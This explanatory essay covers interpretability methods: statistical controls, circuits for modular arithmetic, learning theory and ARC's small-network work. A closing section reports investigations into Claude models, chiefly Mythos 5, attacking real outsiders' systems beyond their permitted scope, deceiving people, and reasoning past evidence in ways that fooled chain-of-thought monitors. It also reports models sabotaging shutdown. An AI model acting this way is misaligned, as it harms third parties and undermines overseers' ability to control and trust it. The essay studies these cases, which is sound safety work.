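In the dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. A pollster estimates a population's opinion from a sample and reports a margin of error. A researcher looking for a circuit also works from a sample, made up of a limited number of prompts and interventions, and a different sample might have given a different circuit.

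The first step is a null hypothesis, which here is that the method would do just as well on a network without the proposed mechanism. To test it, a researcher runs the whole analysis on the real network and on *B* randomised ones, then calculates

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}$$

*T* is the method's score, such as a probe's accuracy, and the numerator counts the random networks that scored at least as well as the real one. A small fraction is evidence against the null hypothesis. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

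Méloux and colleagues compared trained models with 100 random networks on three probing tasks. Sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on random versions at any layer. Part-of-speech probes did significantly better on the trained model only in the middle layers. In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of a small Pythia model. They could explain about 45% of the variation from the embeddings alone, before the first layer. This fell to about 38% by the final layer of the random networks, while probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better.

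The geography result also shows why the choice of null matters. The researchers kept the trained embeddings in the randomised models, so the test covered only what the later layers add. With random embeddings, it would have tested whether the whole model had learned any geography. Other options are to shuffle the labels, randomise a single block of layers, or use a half-trained model. Some of these take little compute even for a large model.

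Beating a random network is easy, however. In the example with two copies of the input, the explanation that mentions only A and the one that mentions only B would both do it. Méloux and colleagues therefore ask researchers to also state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error over those questions. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them, or at least say that the evidence fits them equally well. If even the best has a large error, the researcher considered the wrong kinds of explanation.

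A researcher could still pick questions on which a favourite explanation does well, but readers would be able to see the choice. The proposal isn't meant for exploratory work, which aims to come up with hypotheses. That exception is sensible as long as people don't later cite the hypotheses as findings.

### Can several explanations be true?

One reply to the counting experiments is that science often has more than one good explanation of the same thing, as Williams and colleagues argued from biology. Méloux and colleagues mention a closer parallel in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion using different basic quantities but predict the same result for every experiment. If 45,000 accounts of a network are related in the same way, having so many is not a problem.

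Researchers can find out by looking for an experiment where the two explanations predict different results. "Only A matters" and "only B matters" make opposite predictions about what happens when a researcher sets A to 1, so they can't both be true at any level. The reply is more convincing for the neuron that is either an AND gate or an OR gate. A more detailed description, that the neuron's activation rises with the number of inputs that are 1, includes both readings and explains why each fits. The permutation networks are an intermediate case. The two early accounts were compatible, but this became clear only after Wu and colleagues found the structure that connects them, and neither account was sufficient alone.

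Sun and Toneva developed a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether a network's own variants resemble it more than the other network does. If the two networks share an algorithm, this should happen only about half the time. The score runs from 0, for networks that are easy to tell apart, to 1.

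They tested it on networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list, in various ways, and two counted. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Whether two sorting networks "do the same thing" thus depends on whether the description distinguishes one way of sorting from another. But at any level of description that separates sorting from counting, only one of the two correctly describes a given network.

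On the task of choosing the right name, pairs of models within the Pythia and GPT-2 families scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average, and pairs across the families scored 0.13. These scores agree with earlier studies of the models' circuits. But the method requires specifying which parts of a model can be safely altered, and for these models that information came from the same studies. If the circuits reported in those studies are wrong or unstable, the comparison may be too.

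The claim that two explanations are both true needs its own evidence. Someone who makes this claim should be able to translate one explanation into the other, or both into a more detailed third, and show that they predict the same result for every intervention that both describe.

### Controls to look for

A reader can check a paper for these controls without repeating any of its experiments:

- The researchers ran the same analysis on a suitable random network and reported both scores.
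- They compared each intervention with an equally strong change to an unrelated feature or a random direction.
- They repeated the search with resampled prompts and other reasonable settings, and reported how much the results overlapped.
- They tested the explanation on inputs that they had not used to find it.
- They named at least one serious rival and ran an experiment for which it predicts a different result.
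- They stated which inputs the explanation covers and which alternatives remain open.

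## Moving from single cases to a general theory

An explanation could pass all these checks and still cover only one behaviour in one network. A theory would have to connect such cases and predict new ones. Researchers have come closest to that with modular addition, the arithmetic used to add hours on a clock.

### The network that learned clock arithmetic

On a twelve-hour clock, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. Mathematicians call this modular addition, and the number at which the count starts again, here 12, is the modulus. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do modular addition with a modulus of 113. The network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and has to give the highest score to their sum modulo 113. The input contains no information about the order of the numbers, such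 as that 5 comes after 4.

The trained network turns numbers into angles, and does so at several frequencies *k*, where the angle for one unit is *ω* = 2π*k*/113. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The embedding turns *a* into the sine and cosine of *ωa*, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It does the same for *b*.
2. Attention and the neurons combine these into the sine and cosine of *ω*(*a* + *b*), using the identities that schools teach in trigonometry.
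3. The output weights give each possible answer *c* a score that depends on how close its angle is to the angle of the sum:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k\cos\big(\omega_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, which happens when *c* is the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. At *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. At *k* = 50, that answer scores −0.94, but an answer that is off by nine scores 0.99. Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency, so it has the highest total when the scores are added together. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

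Nanda and colleagues read the algorithm from the weights and activations, then confirmed it by ablating particular frequencies. Knowing the algorithm also helped them explain grokking. Researchers had discovered that effect by accident when one of them went on holiday and left a network training, and its accuracy on new sums suddenly rose from poor to high (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*). Nanda and colleagues could now measure how far the circular algorithm had developed at each point in training. They found that it had grown gradually, well before the jump. The memorised answers had been interfering with it, and accuracy rose when training removed them.

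That is a how-actually account of a whole network, and it also explained a puzzle about training. But it covered only one task and one kind of network.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks on the same task and found that many of them used another algorithm. They named the first one the Clock and the second the Pizza. A Pizza network also puts the two numbers on a circle, at angles *α* and *β*, but then it adds the coordinates of the two points:

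$$(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta,\ \sin\alpha+\sin\beta)=2\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Big)$$

The bracket on the right depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. When the two points are nearly opposite each other, the factor in front is close to zero and the network can hardly distinguish one line from another. A second circle with a different frequency changes the angle between the points, so they are usually no longer opposite. This may be why these networks often contain several imperfect copies of the algorithm.

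Zhong and colleagues could make networks switch sharply between the Clock method and another algorithm by changing the networks' width and attention strength. So it would have been wrong to generalise from the original study that small transformers add by the Clock method, even though the study itself contained no mistake.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that the two kinds of network nonetheless share an algorithm at a more abstract level, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 4. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows down the answer, and several together identify it. This description covers more networks than "Clock" does, but it leaves out how a network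 combines its two inputs, which is where Clock and Pizza differ.

Modular multiplication looked like a harder counterexample. Networks learn it just as well, but researchers who looked for a few clean frequencies found nearly every frequency present, and concluded that these networks used something messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had looked for the wrong kind of frequency. With a modulus of 7, only the remainder after dividing by 7 matters, and every number except 0 is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can therefore add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder of 12. With the numbers arranged by exponent, the embedding became sparse and the neurons fell into clean groups, because the network was turning multiplication into addition.

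The work on permutations belongs to the same family, since a rotation by an angle is a simple case of the matrices that *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) describes. Mathematicians have also proved that a Fourier solution of this kind maximises the margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. This begins to explain why training would find such a solution. Together these results form a small theory with connected claims and a fairly clear range, namely small networks that learn one exact mathematical operation.

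### What stays the same

The equivalent question for language models is what stays the same when the random seed, size or training stage changes. The best-studied behaviour is choosing the right name, as in the sentence about Juana and Kristi. A 2024 study led by Tigges found that Pythia models of every size it examined used the same algorithm for this, although the larger ones needed more components. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium also share a circuit, which differs from the one in Pythia. Hu and colleagues conclude from these two studies that algorithms stay fairly constant across training, task and size while the parts that carry them out change. Sparse autoencoders gave a similar result across random seeds, in that subspaces were stable but single features were not.

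If this held widely, it would save a lot of work. Sun and Toneva point out that someone who wanted to know how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model chooses names could study the 160-million-parameter one instead. They also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it names parts of speech. The two processes were more similar when the next token was a full stop or a closing bracket than for tokens in general, as one would expect if predicting those tokens depends mainly on grammar.

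However, two families of transformer that both predict English text handle even a repeated name differently. Two of the smaller Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. It would be unwise to assume without checking that a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku holds for another developer's model, or even for a later Claude.

Representations seem to vary less than algorithms do. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that networks arrange their inputs in similar ways even when they are trained from different random starts, on different collections of images, or one on images and the other on text. The similarity increases as models get larger and better. In one experiment, image generators with different designs produced almost the same picture from the same random noise. But the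 degree of similarity depends on how it is measured, and work from 2026 suggests that some of the apparent convergence comes from the choice of measure. Networks can also share a representation but use different algorithms, as Clock and Pizza networks do when they both put numbers on circles.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think these regularities are the beginnings of a theory. It would describe mathematically how training proceeds, what representations it produces, what the final weights are like and how well the network performs, but it would not be a theory of circuits. They call it learning mechanics, because training moves a network through the space of possible parameters much as forces move an object. Like the physics of gases, it would describe averages over many parts rather than what each part does. They want it to start from first principles, make numerical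 predictions that experiments can refute, and specify where it no longer holds.

Some of its results come from networks simple enough to solve on paper. If one removes the non-linear step from every neuron, the whole network only multiplies its input by a series of matrices:

$$f(x)=W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1\,x$$

A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix can, yet it learns in distinct stages. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, from suitable starting conditions, it learns the strongest relation between inputs and outputs first and the weaker ones later. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

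Other results come from analysing networks with infinitely many neurons per layer. Such a network can learn in two ways, depending on how strongly its output is scaled. In the "lazy" case, each weight hardly moves, but the tiny changes add up to a good fit. In the "rich" case, the weights reorganise around structure in the data. Finite networks show both behaviours. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. With a small output multiplier, 0.1, its weights gather around the three directions that the smaller network uses. With a multiplier of 30, the error still falls, but the weights stay roughly where they started, so a researcher looking for the three directions would not find them. Interpretability researchers could eventually use results like this to predict when to expect features at all.

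A third group consists of regularities that someone measured first and explained afterwards. The sharpness of a network is the steepest curvature of its loss around the current parameters. When researchers train on all the data at once with step size *η*, the sharpness usually climbs to about 2/*η* and stays there. The number comes from a short calculation. In a bowl-shaped valley with curvature *s*, one training step takes a position *x* to

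$$x'=x-\eta s x=(1-\eta s)\,x$$

If *s* is greater than 2/*η*, the bracket is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands further from it than it started. In a real network, these oscillations push the parameters towards flatter ground, which brings the sharpness back down. Researchers have made quantitative predictions from this account that closely match experiments, although they still can't fully explain why the sharpness climbs.

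The theory already has some practical use. It is impractical for developers to try many learning rates on a very large model. They can instead tune a small model and reuse its learning rate on a large one, if they scale the settings with the network's width as the infinite-width theory recommends.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their solvable non-linear models each capture only part of learning and that no framework connects them. They expect that building up to large language models will take considerable time, and that the theory will fail for many small or handcrafted networks. Interpretability has had its most complete successes in those small or handcrafted networks, so for now the two approaches are strongest on different kinds of networks.

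### Why scaling laws predict without explaining

Scaling laws are the best-known regularity on their list. Within a family of models, the loss falls as a power of the model's size *N*, as long as data and computing power keep up:

$$L(N)\propto N^{-\alpha}$$

If loss falls as a power of model size with an exponent *α* of 0.074, each doubling of the model cuts the loss by 5%. A developer can fit this formula to small models and predict the loss of a larger one before training it. But the formula doesn't describe the network's parts or activities, so the developer can't use it to work out what would happen if the network's internal workings were different.

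There are several proposed explanations, including the geometry of the data, superposition and the structure of the tasks that text involves. The last of these is easy to sketch. Suppose predicting text takes an enormous number of separate skills, and the *k*th most common is needed with a frequency proportional to *k* to the power −(1 + *α*). If a network of size *N* learns the *N* most common skills, the loss that remains comes from the rest:

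$$\sum_{k>N}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

The result is a power law with the right shape, but the rival explanations also produce one, so a good fit can't decide between them. As a better test, Simon and colleagues propose predicting the exponent from the data and the design before training anything. Nobody can yet do this reliably in realistic settings. Scaling laws are therefore roughly like Kepler's laws of planetary motion before Newton explained them, whereas the 2/*η* rule has already been at least partly explained.

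### Physics and biology

Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as the biology of deep learning and their own project as its physics. They call interpretability "largely a qualitative science" because it relies more on people's judgements of what they see than on compact mathematical principles. They don't mean this as a criticism, since meaningful functions are hard to write down in mathematics. People train networks to tell cats from dogs because nobody can write a formula that does it. Interpretability does have methods that produce numbers, such as interchange interventions and compact proofs, but it lacks equations that hold from one case to the next.

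Proponents of learning mechanics, a proposed theory of training, think it could help interpretability in two ways. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that features are directions, that each mechanism involves a limited set of components, that few features matter on any one input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training could show when each assumption should hold or fail. It could also explain how mechanisms form, as evolution explains how organs came about. Interpretability research, in turn, finds phenomena for the theory to explain, such as induction heads and the circular representations in modular arithmetic, which have prompted mathematical work on why training produces them.

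This division of labour seems sensible, but we couldn't work out what the refusal direction does from a theory of averages alone. Someone would also have to show how the statistics of training lead to that direction in a chat model, and so far researchers have shown such a connection only for much simpler mechanisms.

### Explaining very small networks completely

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts with a single trained network and asks whether anyone can explain it completely. In January 2026, it published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks in one family read a list of numbers, one at a time, and report the position of the second largest.

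ARC's standard for an explanation is that someone who understands a network should be able to estimate its accuracy from its parameters, without running it on examples, as closely as random testing would with the same amount of computation. Compact proofs have a similar purpose, but ARC asks for a good estimate rather than a guarantee.

The 10-parameter network, which compares two numbers, meets the standard easily. The difference between its two output scores is always

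$$\Delta=a_0x_0-a_1x_1$$

where the positive coefficients *a* change from one region of inputs to another. In four of the six regions, the sign of the difference is bound to be right. In the other two, the coefficients ought to be equal and are off by about one part in 2¹¹. The wrong answers all fall in the resulting sliver, which gives an error rate of roughly 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000. That is very close to the measured rate, and random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to find it.

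ARC also has a stricter test, surprise accounting, which counts the bits of luck in everything checked in the explanation, such as whether a parameter is positive. The total here is about 40 bits. Selecting these parameters in training plausibly took at least that many, so nothing seems to be left unexplained. Checking the regions one by one works only because there are six, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation.

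ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to shorten the list of checks for a network with 32 parameters, and they believe they more or less understand it. They only partly understand the next network they studied closely, which has 432 parameters and finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others store the largest number with some other input left out. These values help identify the second largest number because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second largest. The researchers built a network by hand on this principle that is 99% accurate. But it has 22 neurons, they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it, and they couldn't use their partial understanding to estimate the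 trained network's accuracy well.

Five labelled neurons and a working copy would make a respectable circuit paper by the field's usual standards. Yet in a talk seven months later, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which ARC published in May 2026, estimates a random network's average output by passing a summary of the likely activations through its layers, including their averages, variances and some more complicated correlations. For layers of width *n*, this method takes about 1/*n* of the time needed to reach the same accuracy by running the network on random inputs. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation. Its advantage is even greater for rare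 outputs, which random inputs may never produce.

The method relies on the activations staying close to a bell curve, but training can create structure that the method leaves out. ARC hopes to add an "advice" file that would record this structure as training creates it. In 2026, when ARC announced a contest for better methods, it acknowledged that trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models".

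Success would also look strange to most interpretability researchers. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation may be as long and unreadable as the network, because only an algorithm needs to use it. Accepting such explanations would mean giving up the optimism that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider essential to the field. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked the ideas but wanted ARC to use them to test the assumptions behind existing analyses, instead of treating them as the foundation of a "universal theory of interpretability".

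### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to make the networks easier to explain. OpenAI trained transformers in which each neuron connects to only a few others, so the circuit that closes a quotation in code fits in one diagram. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching closing mark.

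Removing more connections from a model of a given size makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models offer a better trade-off. However, the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections, and commercial models have many billions.

The circuits are real mechanisms of the sparse networks that contain them, but they may not explain how ordinary models work, because a network that can use all its connections may solve the task differently. Changing the attention strength can turn the Clock algorithm into the Pizza algorithm, so removing most of the connections could easily change the algorithm too. The researchers have begun to link sparse networks to existing dense ones, which would address this problem.

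### Bundles of local rules

There may be no short theory of how large models work. Text is full of idioms, names, facts and exceptions, and a network that predicts it well must have stored many of them. Training keeps whatever improves predictions, so a rough rule that usually works can survive alongside a general procedure. If a large model consists mostly of such rules, no short account of it will be accurate.

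Arithmetic is a good test of this argument because a short, general procedure for it exists. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it doesn't seem to use the method that schools teach. According to Queloz and Beckmann's summary of Anthropic's attribution graph, one pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, another uses the final digits to work out that it ends in 5, and the two together give 95. Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in other language models and found what they called a bag of heuristics. Queloz and Beckmann also describe work by Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 twenty times for a circuit that could do a task alone, each time penalising connections that earlier searches had used. They kept finding new circuits with little overlap. If a model needs several partial methods to add two numbers, a simple account of how it gives legal advice seems unlikely.

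But evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, a model of moderate size, suggests the opposite. The study of its base-10 addition traced the computation to just 28 neurons in layer 18, which the model uses for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is eight months after June, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The neurons use circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and 19 share a position on the circle of period 5 but have different positions on the circle of period 20. This method closely resembles the one in the tiny networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, although Llama is a general-purpose model that wasn't trained specially for arithmetic.

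It also shows that having many parallel parts doesn't make something a heap. Each circle is ambiguous alone, and so is each of Haiku's two pathways, but in each case the parts combine into a procedure whose conditions we can state. For example, Haiku's rough estimate has to be within 5 of the true answer. If it were further off, the model should tend to miss by exactly ten, which a researcher could check.

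Another reply is that a theory needn't list the rules. In the sketch of the scaling law above, the network is only a collection of separate skills, yet its overall loss follows a simple formula. Simon and colleagues make a similar point when they compare a complete description to a map as large as the world. On this view, a theory is still possible, but anyone who needs to know about a particular rule will still have to look for it.

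Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, accepts that explanations of large models may be enormous but bets that they exist. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he argues that when a calculation gives a surprising result, mathematicians and physicists have in essentially every case eventually understood why. He sees no reason why neural networks should differ except in size. He is much less sure that anyone can find these explanations with resources comparable to those used to train the network, and gives it less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

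The complexity of large models is a convincing argument against a short account of everything they do, but a much weaker one against a theory of which mechanisms training produces and when. For modular addition, Zhong and colleagues charted where the Clock algorithm gives way to the Pizza algorithm as they changed the model's width and attention. Researchers don't have a comparable chart for language models. With one, they could predict whether a new model adds with one shared mechanism or a collection of rough rules before examining its internals.

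## Finding out why a model misbehaved

Researchers can't yet predict from a model's training which mechanisms it will contain, so they usually look for the cause of misbehaviour after it has happened. They had several serious cases to investigate in 2026. In four incidents, Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. A set-up mistake had connected the models to the real internet. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found similar behaviour in its own tests, where it had allowed internet access on purpose.

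Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers the four incidents. In October, Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of AISI's tests. Both organisations established what had happened, considered possible causes, read the transcripts and reran them with changes. For the September assessment, Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and searched its training data.

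### Establishing what happened

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts in which models had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

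UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs of seven models, which took 19 actions outside the permitted scope across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it went beyond the scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. In the worst run, it tried to compromise a stranger's software project and deceived people in the attempt. AISI found no resulting harm. The model was given a very hard task and open internet access, with its cyber safeguards switched off, so the 21% figure can't be used to estimate how often it would do this in ordinary use.

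How investigators describe the behaviour matters at this stage, because a description can already include an explanation. "The model attacked a company it believed to be simulated" explains the attack as well as describing it, unlike "the model attacked a real company". Anthropic gave this kind of explanation in July. Its models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. In September, it withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

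### Possible causes

Between them, the two organisations considered at least five explanations. Each predicts something different:

- The model honestly mistook real targets for simulated ones. Clear evidence that they are real should then stop it.
- The model thought it had permission. Evidence about permission should then matter more than evidence about reality.
- The model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning and AISI calls motivated reasoning. It should then judge the same evidence differently when nothing depends on the answer.
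- The model was reckless. It should then continue even while it acknowledges possible harm.
- The task left no permitted way to succeed. The model should then behave well when it can solve the task or give up.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, faulty instructions in some of UK AISI's runs ruled out using the network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. But UK AISI found that the model also exceeded its scope in some runs where it had everything it needed. An impossible task may therefore make this behaviour more likely, but the behaviour can occur without one.

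In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model's inability to quit the task seems to have mattered more. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a software fault prevented it from doing so. It tried to end the task seven more times before the run ended. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. When Anthropic reran that moment with a command for abandoning the task, the model used the command within four turns every time.

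### What the transcripts support

Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action the model had taken during the incident, without any context. The copies classified 79% of these outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had treated only 1% as signs of the real internet and had attributed 72% to a simulation. It did not address whether the other 27% were real.

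This gap shows that the context changed how the model read the evidence, but some change would be reasonable. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, and part of its environment was simulated. Suppose a fair-minded observer starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent pieces would make the real internet slightly more likely, because 2⁷ is 128. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The evidence it saw wasn't independent, since a very good simulation would produce all of it, but a fair-minded observer should still have become more confident that the internet was real.

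Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. That share later fell almost to zero, then partly recovered near the end. The acknowledgements became rarer while the observations were accumulating, which is better evidence of bias than the gap between 79% and 1%.

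Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI studied the same question by examining the model's arguments. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the software project's owner was real. In the most common one, the model noticed a file used to instruct an AI coding assistant and concluded that the owner must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the owner was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable.

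That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the owner was real. Good arguments were available for the true conclusion, so a model needed bad ones mainly to defend the false one. The researchers could repeat the test with a simulated owner to see whether the model then makes errors in the other direction. Their comparison between models doesn't have this problem. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 "likely" engages in a form of motivated reasoning. They think the motive is to complete the task, but say this is difficult to analyse.

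All this evidence comes from the model's own words, and small changes in a question can alter the answer. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but this rose to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. The model's reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read the chain of thought after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

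### Changing what the model reads

Both organisations therefore went back to chosen points in the transcripts, changed the text and let the model continue. These interventions on the model's input show which information affects its behaviour, but not how the model processes it.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic's researchers added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It went ahead with the plan in about 45% of reruns, with or without the signs. Weakening the stated belief didn't change how often the model went ahead, so a sincere belief that it was in a simulation can't be the whole explanation.

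Mythos 5's belief about the host still mattered to some extent. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have needed certainty before it would stop, whereas a person with ordinary caution would stop at a serious possibility of harm.

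Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely.

When a run gets too long for a model's memory, a summary replaces the earlier text and the model continues from there. In AISI's experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from just before the harmful step, adding up to 16 clarifications that the owner was a real person and the internet was real. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 reruns even with all 16. Adding a section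 that explicitly forbade the attack reduced this to three of 25.

These results seem to conflict, because one line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment and 16 clarifications failed to stop it in AISI's. The difference may be due to where the text appeared. Anthropic's line was in the newest output, while AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary, and by then the model had already acted against the same person. The momentum effect would predict this. Moving the same sentence between the two positions in one run would test whether position matters.

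AISI's findings about the other models it tested depended heavily on which question the researchers asked. Six of seven frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked whether the owner was real, only three models had a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They didn't test this because it would require detailed information about how developers trained the models.

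Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and Anthropic's researchers got the clearest explanation by editing transcripts. The model had recognised that the company was real, so they compared evidence about whether the company was real with evidence about whether the model had permission.

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's system |
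|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's message forbidding access | 0% |

After the notice, nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages or data. The model's behaviour thus depended on whether it seemed to have permission, and hardly at all on further evidence that the company was real. Its error was assuming it had permission without checking, and it questioned that assumption in only 1.5% of reruns. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both attacked outsiders in the same kind of exercise, but the evidence suggests different causes.

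Good behaviour needs the same scrutiny. The internal research model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, which looks like caution. But when Anthropic's researchers reran the next ten actions many times, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. The rate fell to zero when they replaced the company's name with an invented one. The name did influence the model, but someone who read only the original transcript would have greatly overestimated its influence.

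### When the instructions are at fault

Rewording a prompt is sometimes enough to remove the behaviour. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety company, reported that several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working on a task. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* describes Palisade's suggestion that models may be developing a "survival drive". Critics blamed ambiguous instructions and poor training incentives.

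Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in one of Palisade's test environments. The team specialises in interpretability, but it relied mainly on reading the model's reasoning and rewording the prompt. In its reasoning, the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

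This is strong evidence that the original behaviour didn't come from a drive powerful enough to override clear instructions, but it doesn't show that ambiguity was the whole cause. The model may still recognise that avoiding shutdown helps it finish a task, but give a clear instruction more weight. Both explanations predict that the clarification will work, but they differ on what would happen if training, rather than a prompt, gave the model a goal that conflicted with being shut down.

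Palisade's researchers responded to critics by rewriting the instructions to be "unambiguous". Later experiments also gave mixed results. Fortune (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which scheming to avoid shutdown dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. In experiments by Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers, also described by Fortune, models protected other models from shutdown, although one of the researchers said the prompts contained no such language. Google DeepMind's diagnosis is convincing for the environment it studied, but each new case of apparent self-preservation needs its own test.

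### What the internal evidence adds

Anthropic used two tools to check whether Mythos 5 internally represented its surroundings as real while writing that they were simulated, which a transcript can't show directly. The natural language autoencoder turns activations into sentences. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word.

The template lens found representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions contained a sign that it was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, but the description at that point mentioned that a real one had loaded.

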